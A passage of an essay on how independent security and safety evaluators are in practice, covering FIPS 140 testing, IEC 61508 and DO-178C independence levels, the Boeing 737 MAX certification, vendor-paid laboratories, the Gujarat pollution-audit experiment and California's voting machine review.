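4. Confirm that anything the command leaves behind is either encrypted with an approved algorithm or inside another validated module.

Two more tests apply if an operator has to follow a procedure to perform the erasure. For every test, the tester must describe the method and summarize the results, not just answer yes or no, so a reviewer can see whether the tester tried every key or only one.

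This limits how lenient a friendly laboratory can be, because it can't skip the erase command or take the vendor's word that the command works. But the tester still has some discretion, because there is no figure for how fast the erasure must be, and the second test doesn't specify how hard the tester must look for the key afterward. Suppose the erase command deleted only the module's record of where a key was stored and left the key itself in memory. A tester who tried only the module's normal commands would find the key unusable, but a thief who could read the memory chip would still recover it.

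A determined tester would inspect the memory or find the fault in the source code, but the test doesn't specify either step. The next assertion, 09.29, requires that nobody can retrieve an erased value, but the tests Schaffer gives for it concern the vendor's documentation and reasoning. NIST's *Table 2*, which lists the tests that involve running the module, has no entry for that assertion. A tester could therefore follow the written tests honestly and still pass the faulty module.

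The program fills such gaps with published guidance, most recently revised on November 20, 2026. An April 2026 change listed in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* shows how much discretion the certifier has had. The program put into writing some things that its reviewers had "always required" when a vendor combines several noisy circuits into one entropy source. It also deleted a restriction that the reviewers had not been applying, and that would have counted against a noise source they considered acceptable.

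Discretion is probably safer with government reviewers than with a laboratory the vendor pays, but unwritten rules are hard for outsiders to check. The program may also consult a forum of vendors, users and laboratories on questions of interpretation, so vendors have some say in what the tests mean.

Specific requirements also let an accreditor break one on purpose and see whether a laboratory notices. Common Criteria's trial evaluations use real products whose flaws nobody knows beforehand. Moore and colleagues instead provide for a specially built module with one or more deliberate violations, which a candidate laboratory must find, document and match to the requirements they break. This gives direct evidence about missed flaws, but the candidate knows it is being tested and presumably tries harder than usual. A planted violation of a written rule also reveals little about whether the laboratory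 would find an attack that the rule's authors never considered. Once a laboratory is accredited, the program treats its ordinary reports as continuing proficiency tests, but nobody has a list of the flaws in the modules those reports cover.

### Vendors that test their own algorithms

Before a module can be certified, its cryptographic algorithms must pass a separate test. A government-controlled server generates inputs, such as keys and messages to encrypt. The laboratory runs the vendor's implementation on them and returns the outputs, and the server compares these with the correct answers. The volume of testing can be large. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, reported that the algorithm certificate for one version of its module ran to 3,366 rows, because the module has many algorithms and runs in many environments.

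A vendor's own laboratory may run these tests if it is accredited. Moore and colleagues call it a first-party laboratory, in the ISO/IEC sense, and restrict it to algorithm testing. It must be organizationally independent of the part of the company that made the product, and its testers may not belong to the development team. Only the laboratory's staff may use the access key that NIST issues for the server. The laboratory must keep its test output for five years and be able to reproduce its results.

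So controlling the test can partly replace having an independent tester. An in-house employee who badly wants the product to pass can't choose easy inputs, accept a nearly right answer or stop testing early. In IEEE's terms, the server supplies much of the technical independence an internal team would otherwise lack. The employee's managerial and financial ties remain, but they matter less because the employee has so little left to decide.

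The server can limit the effect of a biased tester's judgment, but it receives only the answers and can't verify which software produced them. A dishonest tester could pass the server's questions to another company's correct software and return those results. This is presumably why an in-house laboratory needs accreditation, staff from outside the development team, and records that would let someone repeat the test.

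Even a test run honestly covers only some of the possible inputs, though random sampling works well against accidental bugs. If a bug affects a fraction *q* of inputs and the server draws *n* inputs at random, the chance of missing the bug is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a bug that affects one input in a thousand, a test with 1,000 inputs would miss it 37% of the time, and a test with 10,000 would miss it about once in 22,000 attempts.

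A developer could hide a back door by making it respond only to a single 128-bit key. Testing a million random keys would then have about a 3 in 10<sup>33</sup> chance of triggering it. An independent laboratory running the same test would be just as unlikely to find the back door, and would have to read the source code to have a realistic chance.

NIST hopes to automate much more of the process. In a March status report, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as tools that would let organizations test their own products against FIPS 140-3 and report the results directly to NIST. Such tools could extend in-house testing from algorithms to whole modules, though NIST has also described a more modest step, automating the acceptance of evidence from accredited parties.

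This automation doesn't offer the same protection as the algorithm server. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* divides the tests into reviews of documents, inspections of source code, and tests that exercise the module or its physical defenses. To show that an erase command works, a tester submits evidence such as log files and screenshots. According to NIST's *Findings and Recommendations for Future Work*, the new server can check submissions for completeness and accuracy before a reviewer sees them. That should catch careless reports, but the server doesn't perform the erasure, so a tester could fabricate a log that passes its checks. If in-house staff produced such evidence for whole modules, the results would depend much more on their honesty and skill than they do when the algorithm server supplies the test inputs.

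### When control of the test is not enough

Algorithm testing works because the examiner knows the correct answer. Entropy sources can't be tested this way. The program has software that estimates randomness from samples of a source's output, but samples alone can't establish that the source is unpredictable. A software generator that starts from a fixed secret number can pass statistical tests for randomness, yet anyone who knows the number can predict all of its output. The laboratory therefore has to explain where the unpredictability comes from, and a reviewer has to judge the explanation. NIST does not currently accredit in-house laboratories for this work. The handbook gives no reason, but the restriction makes sense because the result depends so much on the judgment of whoever writes the analysis.

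The erasure test has a clear right outcome, but an adaptive attacker can use commands that aren't on the tester's list or send them in an unexpected order, and a test server can't include attacks nobody has thought of. Researchers extracted keys from the IBM 4758, a security processor validated at the highest FIPS 140 level, by sending legitimate commands in a combination its designers had not foreseen.

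Both problems arise for machine learning defenses, but it is easy to mistake where the first one occurs. The right answers for an image classifier are usually known. A stop sign is still a stop sign after an attacker changes a few pixels, so a neutral server could send altered images to a developer's model and grade its answers. This would guard against misreported results and some kinds of selective testing.

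The server usually lacks information about which alteration would do the most damage to this particular model. Testing with a fixed set of altered images measures resistance to that set, and a developer who has seen earlier sets can tune a defense to pass the next one. To find the worst alteration, someone has to study the defense and design an attack specifically for it, called an *adaptive attack*. The result depends on that person's skill and motivation, and the developer's own staff have little reason to want the attack to succeed.

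## IEC 61508 and DO-178C: more independence where failure is worse

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 apply the same conflict-of-interest rules to a laboratory at every assurance level. The safety standards IEC 61508 and DO-178C require more independence as the possible harm gets worse, and recent proposals for AI audits also include graded assurance levels. IEC 61508 increases the organizational separation between the evaluator and the developers, while DO-178C increases the number of tasks that need a second person. Under either standard, a large company can do all of this work in-house, so much depends on whether employees can judge their colleagues' work honestly. The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of employees being asked to do that.

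### IEC 61508: how far away the assessor must be

A typical safety function under IEC 61508 shuts a fuel valve when a boiler overheats. Each function gets a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliably it must work. At SIL 3, a function that rarely has to act may fail at most about once in a thousand times it is needed.

Before the hazard is present, someone must carry out a *functional safety assessment*, examining the evidence and judging whether the system is safe enough. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), from an industry group called The 61508 Association, contrasts this with *validation*, which compares the finished system with its requirements. An assessor must also ask whether the requirements were adequate. Independence from the designers should help, since the people who wrote the requirements presumably thought they were.

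The standard defines three distances:

- An *independent person* takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An *independent department* is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An *independent organization* is separate from the responsible organizations in its management and other resources.

These definitions apply to one phase of a project at a time. Read literally, they would let an engineer who wrote the safety requirements later assess the code as the independent person, even though a fault in the code may come from those requirements.

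Two tables set the minimum level of independence, and both follow the same pattern. The first is based on the consequence of a failure and covers the hazard analysis and other early work, along with installation, operation and later changes. The second is based on SIL and covers the design and construction of the system, including its software. Both appear in IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the first edition. The SIL table in the current edition, from 2010, follows the same pattern, as given in *Functional Safety Assessments* by the control-system maker Yokogawa.

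| Minimum assessor | Consequence of failure | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minor injury | 1 |
| Independent person or department, depending on the project | One death, or serious permanent injury to one or more people | 2 |
| Independent department or organization, depending on the project | Several deaths | 3 |
| Independent organization | Very many deaths | 4 |

A SIL reflects how often the danger arises and what other safeguards exist, as well as the severity of the consequence, so a consequence and a SIL in the same row aren't equivalent. A function might need only SIL 1 even though the accident it helps prevent could kill several people. In that case, the hazard analysis would need an assessor from another department at least, while any competent engineer who hadn't worked on the controller could assess its design.

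In the two middle rows, the current edition marks the nearer assessor X1 and the more distant one X2, and only one of the marks applies to a given project. X2 becomes more appropriate when the company has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex or has few standardized features, or the design or its technology is new. Once X2 applies, IEC treats the nearer assessor as insufficient. Yokogawa, which sells assessments, says more loosely that an independent department can assess a SIL 3 function but an independent organization is preferable. A company with a complicated new SIL 3 controller could take that as permission to use the nearer assessor.

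There is no formula for weighing these factors. Unless a standard for its industry settles the question, the company chooses and writes down its reasons. A company that wants a cheaper assessment therefore has a motive to describe its design as familiar.

IEC allows an independent organization to be part of the same company if it is skilled in risk assessment and is separate, in management and other resources, from the people responsible for the main development. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the SIL table for mining equipment and called the most distant assessor a "third party", but their definition includes a division or subsidiary of the same company. ISO/IEC would call most such assessors first parties. In IEEE's terms, these degrees of separation mainly concern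 managerial independence, and even a well-separated in-house unit has the same owners as the product it might reject.

Under IEC 61508, both the assessors and the managers responsible for safety in the phases being assessed must approve the assessment plan, which sets the scope, the resources and the assessors' level of independence. Involving the managers is practical because the assessors need their staff and records, and the standard entitles the assessors to both. But a manager who fears the result could refuse to approve the plan unless its scope is narrowed.

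The amount of work an assessor does may matter as much as which organization the assessor belongs to. According to Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, an outside company often does the assessment. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two visiting and interviewing, and they spot-check the main documents instead of reading everything. That may be enough to notice a missing hazard or an untested function, but an outsider with so little time is unlikely to find a subtle software fault.

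The assessors finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Stuart Nunns of the engineering company ABB warns that project teams may draw assessors into discussing detailed fixes, deadlines and costs. In *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, he recommends a code of conduct under which assessors give advice only if it can't compromise their independence. Assessors would presumably have to judge for themselves whether it could, much as FIPS 140 laboratories must distinguish clarification from design help.

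IEC 61508 has been less specific about who may do *verification*, the everyday checking of each phase's output against what that phase was supposed to produce. The 1997 draft left the degree of independence for this work to industry-specific standards. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds binding tables of minimum independence for verification and validation as well as for assessment. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

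### Related standards for process plants and cars

IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, requires less independence of assessors. Nunns notes that its requirement doesn't vary with the consequences or the SIL. The assessment team needs at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team, but that person may work in the same department. A SIL 3 shutdown system at a refinery could therefore pass with an assessor less independent than IEC 61508 requires for the controller inside it.

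This is defensible because plants often build these systems from certified devices, so an assessor has already examined the most novel design work. But that assessor judged the controller without knowing which sensors the refinery would use or where it would mount them.

The timing is looser too. IEC 61511 describes five assessments, and Lundteigen lists the two during design as optional. The first mandatory one comes after installation, just before start-up. An assessor who finds a basic design error at that stage has to report it to people who have a finished plant and want to run it.

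ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a four-step scale to grade how independent a reviewer must be from the author of a piece of safety work. At I0 the review is only recommended. At I1 someone other than the author must do it, and at I2 the two must also report to different immediate superiors. At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The standard has four hazard levels, and the overall safety assessment requires at least I0 at the second, I2 at the third and I3 at the highest. The review of the hazard analysis must meet I3 at every level, which is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the level, and an underestimate there would weaken every later review.

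### DO-178C: a second person for each task

DO-178C grades independence by task. A verification activity is independent if someone other than the item's developer performs it, and the item can be as small as one requirement or one source code file. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a company that sells testing tools, explains that this is meant to keep a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. For example, if a programmer misreads a speed limit in knots as miles per hour and also writes the test, the test will repeat the mistake and the code will pass.

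This protects mainly against honest mistakes. It does less against pressure, because the second person doesn't have to work for a different company or even have a different manager. Two programmers with the same boss and deadline may check each other's code. Two coauthors of a paper on a machine learning defense could also meet the definition if one designed the defense and the other attacked it, although both would want the paper to succeed.

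A tool may replace the second person if its check is equivalent to a human one. The company may first have to qualify the tool under separate guidance, DO-330, since a faulty checker could approve faulty code without anyone noticing. Tools can also miss errors in the design. LDRA warns that when engineers generate code from a model and then verify it within the same model, the code may match the model and still be wrong about the real world. For example, a sign might be reversed. LDRA recommends additional checks against the requirements.

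DO-178C requires a stronger form of independence for quality assurance staff, who audit whether a project followed its own plans and standards. They must have the authority to ensure that the problems they find get corrected. This is the closest DO-178C comes to protecting a reviewer from an impatient manager, though a quality engineer may hesitate to use that authority against whoever decides on promotions.

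At the higher software levels, the standard requires someone other than the programmer to develop the tests based on low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from directly. The programmer may still write tests based on high-level requirements. According to LDRA's summary of the official guidance, this is because high-level requirements are generally developed more collaboratively. One person's misreading is therefore presumably less likely to go unnoticed.

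There is also an outside certifier. The European regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) as one way to show compliance, though not the only one. A company that uses it should satisfy every objective for its software's level and give EASA the supporting data on request.

### Counting the objectives

The *software level* runs from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. It determines how many objectives the company must meet and how many of them require independence:

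| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | With independence | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 13 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 0 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some guides instead give 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence for levels A to D. The difference is exactly three at every level, so it probably comes from a single group of objectives rather than scattered miscounts. That group seems to be the last table listed in FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which covers liaison with the certification authority and whose three objectives apply at all four levels. Someone who assumed that dealing with a regulator is independent by nature would count them. But DO-178C doesn't mark those objectives as requiring independence, and LDRA leaves the table out of its list of those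 that do, so the lower figures are almost certainly right.

Moving from level B to level A adds only two objectives, but it nearly doubles the verification that needs a second person. One new objective is a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's decisions, and the other is a check on machine code that can't be traced to the source. Another ten objectives apply at both levels but need a second person only at level A. At levels C and D, DO-178C requires independence only in quality assurance, so nobody except the programmer has to check the code.

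The benefit of the extra independence at level A is unclear. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), by Andy German of the defense company QinetiQ, reports that British analysts found no discernible difference between level A and level B code in the C-130J military transport, whose software followed the previous edition of the standard. This evidence comes from one aircraft and a method that finds only some kinds of fault. Good developers may also check their level B software more carefully than the standard requires. Still, if a second person routinely caught many faults that the first one missed, the analysts ought to have found some difference.

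### One controller under both schemes

Suppose a company makes a controller that cuts the fuel to a gas turbine if the rotor spins dangerously fast. For a power station, this function is rated SIL 3 in the hazard analysis. The company also sells a version for aircraft engines, where the software must meet level A because fragments of a burst rotor could tear through the fuselage. Maria writes the code for both versions, and Jonas works at the next desk.

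For the power station, the company has to choose between X1 and X2. If it has built a dozen similar controllers, it can reasonably choose X1 and bring in an assessor from another department. If this controller uses a new processor and a new way of measuring speed, the company should choose X2 and go to an outside firm or to a central safety unit with its own management and resources. Either way, the assessor asks how the designers chose the speed at which the fuel cuts off, checks what happens if a sensor fails, and samples the test records, but may never read Maria's code.

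For the aircraft engine, Jonas can do much of the independent work himself. He checks Maria's code against the low-level requirements and the software design, and writes tests based on those requirements. A third engineer then has to review his test procedures and results, because these also need independent verification. Quality assurance audits the process, and the regulator can ask to see the records. Maria, Jonas and the third engineer may all have the same manager.

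If Maria confuses two units of speed, Jonas will probably notice, because he has to compare her code with the requirements in detail. The power station's assessor, who reads a sample of documents over a few days, could easily miss the mistake.

Suppose instead that Maria's code is perfect but the specified cutoff speed is too high. Jonas will confirm that the code implements the wrong number. The assessor at the power station is supposed to question the number. In aviation, engineers should question it too, but they work under ARP4754B, the separate guidance for whole systems. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that the same guidance is used to determine the software's level. DO-178C takes both the cutoff speed and the level as given. On the 737 MAX, the specification and the level were both wrong in comparable ways.

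### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS worked as specified, and the official inquiries did not blame coding errors, so the kind of checking that Jonas does would not have prevented the crashes. The case is a better test of the certifier's role, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had partly delegated to Boeing.

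US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees examined the company's designs and found that they met the regulations. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. There were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. In effect, the developer's employees did much of the evaluator's job and part of the certifier's.

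In October 2019, Indonesian accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash. These factors included mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, MCAS's dependence on one sensor, and a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board concentrated on the assumptions about pilots. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it, but its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

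The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA had received information about it in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

Investigators for the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee made the strongest case that a lack of independence did harm. They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that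 pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the authorized employees knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA, whose own employees would have had less reason to keep quiet.

Other failures would have been hard for an independent evaluator to avoid. In 2015 one of the company's own authorized employees asked the right question, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design continued to rely on one.

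Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" in its safety assessment, largely because it assumed the pilots would deal with it. A function whose worst failure is major needs only level C software, for which DO-178C requires no independent verification. The computer that ran MCAS also had other functions, which may have required a higher level. But the rating shows the main weakness of graded independence, which is that one optimistic assumption early on can lower the standard of scrutiny for everything that follows. Regulators' independence from Boeing didn't lead them to different assumptions about pilots. FAA engineers worked with the same ones, and European regulators approved the airplane in 2017.

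Boeing also withheld information from evaluators who were fully independent. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. That group had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that MCAS could now operate at much lower speeds than before. The House investigators also found notes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. IEC 61508 gives developers the same incentive to present a new design as a familiar one, because it requires a more independent assessor for novel designs.

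A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue, with improvements. The FAA could hardly hire enough specialists to replace 1,500 Boeing employees, and outsiders would know less about the airplane. But these are better reasons for letting company engineers produce evidence than for letting them decide whether it is good enough.

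Congress kept delegation and changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Some of the changes protect the independence of the employees who represent the FAA:

- The FAA must approve each person that a manufacturer of large airplanes selects.
- These employees may speak directly to FAA staff.
- Supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties.

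Other changes prevent the FAA from delegating decisions about a critical new design feature until its own staff have reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave, and require manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an airplane's path or speed without a command from the pilot. These two changes address the errors behind MCAS more directly than the protections for employees do, and they would be useful even if no Boeing employee had been under pressure.

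The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized the management of these employees, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

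## Laboratories paid by the vendor they judge

Boeing could put pressure on the employees who judged its airplanes because it set their salaries. A commercial laboratory under Common Criteria or FIPS 140 has its own managers, but its income comes from the vendor, who can take the next product elsewhere. The US government originally did computer security evaluation itself, testing products at public expense from 1985 to 2000.

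### How vendors came to pay

The 1970 Defense Department task force wanted testing to serve the agency that would run the computer. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), let the head of that agency decide how long and thorough the tests would be.

However, the task force recommended that the team certifying a system's design come from outside both the agency that would use it and the groups that designed or maintained it. It also wanted some penetration attempts to be unannounced if the information was sensitive enough. An agency that has waited years for a computer may want it to pass almost as much as the manufacturer does, so keeping the agency's staff off the team that certified the design was a sensible precaution.

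When the National Security Agency took on the testing, it used the first American evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) compares the agency's testing to insurers' testing of locks and alarms.

*Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, reports that a vendor needed a government sponsor before the agency would evaluate its product, and that the evaluation then often took two or three years. By then the product was well behind what the same companies were selling to other customers. The Defense Department had hoped that a common standard would enlarge the market for secure computers and lower prices. But few customers wanted an obsolete machine unless a rule required it, so the market stayed small and prices stayed high.

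Under ITSEC, their shared criteria, European governments reserved the highest levels of evaluation for government laboratories and let vendors pay licensed commercial laboratories to do the rest. Anderson calls this "a pernicious innovation" and says the governments wanted to help their defense contractors compete with American suppliers. In 1991, however, the US National Academies' *The Need to Establish an Information Security Foundation* described US efforts as "fragmented and inadequate" and Europe's as gaining momentum.

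When the Cold War ended and military budgets shrank, the United States and its allies replaced their separate schemes with Common Criteria and kept the European practice of having vendors pay the laboratories. The authorities hoped to extend evaluation beyond defense, evaluate more products and lower the cost. More products did get through, and the certified list had 1,472 in 2020. But Anderson estimates that a startup selling hardware that protects cryptographic keys now has to spend several million euros and several years on certification.

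Murdoch and colleagues criticize the results of the change but accept that there were "good economic reasons" for it. Their objection is strongest where people other than the system's owner, such as bank customers, have to rely on the certificate. In those cases, they suggest, manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification.

### The argument against vendor payment

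The argument has three premises:

1. The payer wants a pass.
2. The laboratory wants the payer's next product.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell a lenient evaluation from a strict one.

If all three are true, lenient laboratories gain customers, strict ones lose them, and standards fall. An evaluator can be lenient without taking a bribe or writing anything false, by asking fewer questions or accepting an explanation that needed another day's work.

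The first premise depends on who suffers when the product fails. A vendor whose customers bear the loss wants the certificate and may not care much how thorough the evaluation was, but if it expects to lose those customers after a failure, it has some reason to want the flaws found. Anderson and Fuloria think industrial control systems are closer to the second case, because the companies that run refineries and power stations bear the losses from sabotage and are powerful, well-informed buyers. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one private certifier's tests in its purchasing requirements. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that the companies bearing the loss should drive certification.

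Laboratories' own accounts support the second premise. The evaluation company atsec explains in *About PPs, CC Technical Communities and ITSEFs* that an evaluator typically takes at least two years to train, and that a small laboratory needs to keep its evaluators fully occupied. If a regular client leaves, the laboratory may be paying expensive staff who have no work. Vendors can spend large sums on evaluation. The voting machine maker ES&S says it spends an average of more than $2 million a year with accredited laboratories.

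A fee from the vendor is less worrying when the laboratory has fifty clients of similar size than when it has three. Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

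In addition to the third premise, the argument requires the vendor to see more than outsiders do, because vendors couldn't seek out leniency if nobody could recognize it. This is plausible, since the vendor answers the laboratory's questions and knows how thorough they were, while a buyer sees only the certificate and a public report. If someone later finds a flaw, the laboratory can say, often correctly, that the attack was new.

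Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business because of them. These complaints warrant some caution, since a laboratory that lost clients because it was slow or expensive might prefer to blame its high standards.

Anderson and Fuloria mention a more alarming result from website privacy certification. In 2006 the economist Ben Edelman found that websites carrying a privacy seal from the industry scheme TRUSTe were more than twice as likely as random websites to be malicious. This doesn't show that payment corrupted the certifier. Dishonest sites need a seal more than honest ones do, so a certifier with weak tests could get the same result whoever paid it.

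### Certifiers, licenses and reputation

One reply is that the certifier, not the laboratory, makes the final decision. This guards against crude leniency, such as recording work that nobody did, but it is less useful against an evaluator who tries the standard attacks, documents them properly and doesn't think hard about others.

The certifier can also take away the laboratory's license. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a license is worth $5 million to a laboratory and going easy on a regular client is worth $200,000. A purely selfish laboratory will be strict only if it thinks leniency carries more than a 4% chance of losing the license. The threat can therefore deter leniency even if licenses are rarely taken away, as long as the laboratory believes it could lose its own.

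Murdoch and colleagues, writing in 2012, knew of no laboratory whose license had been revoked, and neither did Anderson and Fuloria. Anderson's 2020 chapter says that no laboratory lost its license under ITSEC. Ross Anderson wrote or co-wrote all three works, so they are closer to one source than to three. Certifiers may have issued private warnings or persuaded a laboratory to leave quietly. Still, laboratories are unlikely to worry much about a penalty that close observers of the schemes have never seen.

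Certifiers have their own reasons to avoid challenging laboratories. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then had to accept the result or undermine confidence in its own laboratories, and Anderson and Fuloria say it accepted. Revoking a laboratory's license presents a similar problem because it casts doubt on every certificate based on that laboratory's work. Smaller penalties, such as sending reports back with awkward questions, may deter more because a certifier can use them often without raising such doubts.

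Reputation is a third possible restraint. If buyers value a certificate more when it comes from a strict laboratory, good vendors will pay for strictness. The paper on the Gujarat experiment described below reports some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in a market with a great deal of false reporting. It also warns that recent American history suggests reputation can't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight, even where a few large firms dominate. A government office that needs a certified product to satisfy a purchasing rule gains nothing by choosing one with a stricter evaluation.

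### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay an auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

On paper, auditors already faced many of the safeguards that defenders of vendor payment recommend. They needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator hardly looked at the reports, because it didn't believe them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of the sample were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

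Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the plants at random and left the rest under the old system for comparison. The experiment ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of an honest audit.
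- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, but the back-checks found them above it at 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where a reading is compliant without looking suspiciously good, while the back-checks placed only 19% there.

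Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the result can't be due simply to honest firms volunteering for the reform. It suggests that much of the false reporting came from the incentives rather than individual auditors' character or skill.

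Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

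This is strong evidence that a vendor-paid market can produce false reports and that changing the incentives can reduce them. It can't establish how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. There is weaker evidence that the bonus mattered by itself, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when it began, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

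Gujarat adopted a version of the reform across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, explains that software now assigns auditors at random. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed. In theory this is a reasonable compromise, because a plant that can't choose its auditor or change the fee has no legal way to reward leniency, even though it pays. Some proposals for auditing AI companies include similar payment models. The experiment doesn't show whether random assignment and fixed fees would be enough without the back-checks and bonuses.

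An 80% improvement is too much to expect in security evaluation. A pollution reading is a routine measurement that a second technician can repeat, so the main obstacles in Gujarat were effort and honesty. An honest, hardworking security evaluator can still miss an attack that matters. A second laboratory might miss it too, so it is hard to base a bonus on accuracy. Common Criteria also started from a better position than Gujarat, because its certifiers read the laboratories' evidence. Changing how laboratories are paid should reduce the share of weak products that pass because the laboratory was lenient, but it won't help with those that pass because nobody knew how to break them.

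### Voting machines in California

American voting machines provide a comparison within computer security, though a much less controlled one. *Testimony of Lawrence Norden*, given on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, objected that vendors chose and directly paid the laboratories that tested their machines. Norden said this created perverse incentives and an appearance of conflict of interest.

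In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, all of which the state had already certified. According to David Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Matt Bishop led the red teams, which attacked the machines, and Wagner led the review of source code and documents.

The red teams were able to compromise all three vendors' systems, according to *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007). Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), with other members of the team that read Sequoia's source code, found significant security weaknesses throughout it. Their report is dated July 20, about seven weeks after the May 31 start date given by the digital rights group EFF. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* records that the state then withdrew its approvals and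 reapproved systems under conditions.

The state's review differed from the laboratories' testing in several ways besides who paid for it, so the source of payment may not explain why the state found the flaws.

The most important difference between the laboratories and California's red teams is probably their assignment. A laboratory checked whether a voting machine conformed to federal standards. The red teams followed a federal advisory committee's call for "open-ended research for vulnerabilities" by testers with complete source code, documentation and working machines. A laboratory could therefore honestly report that a machine met the standard while a red team found a way to break it.

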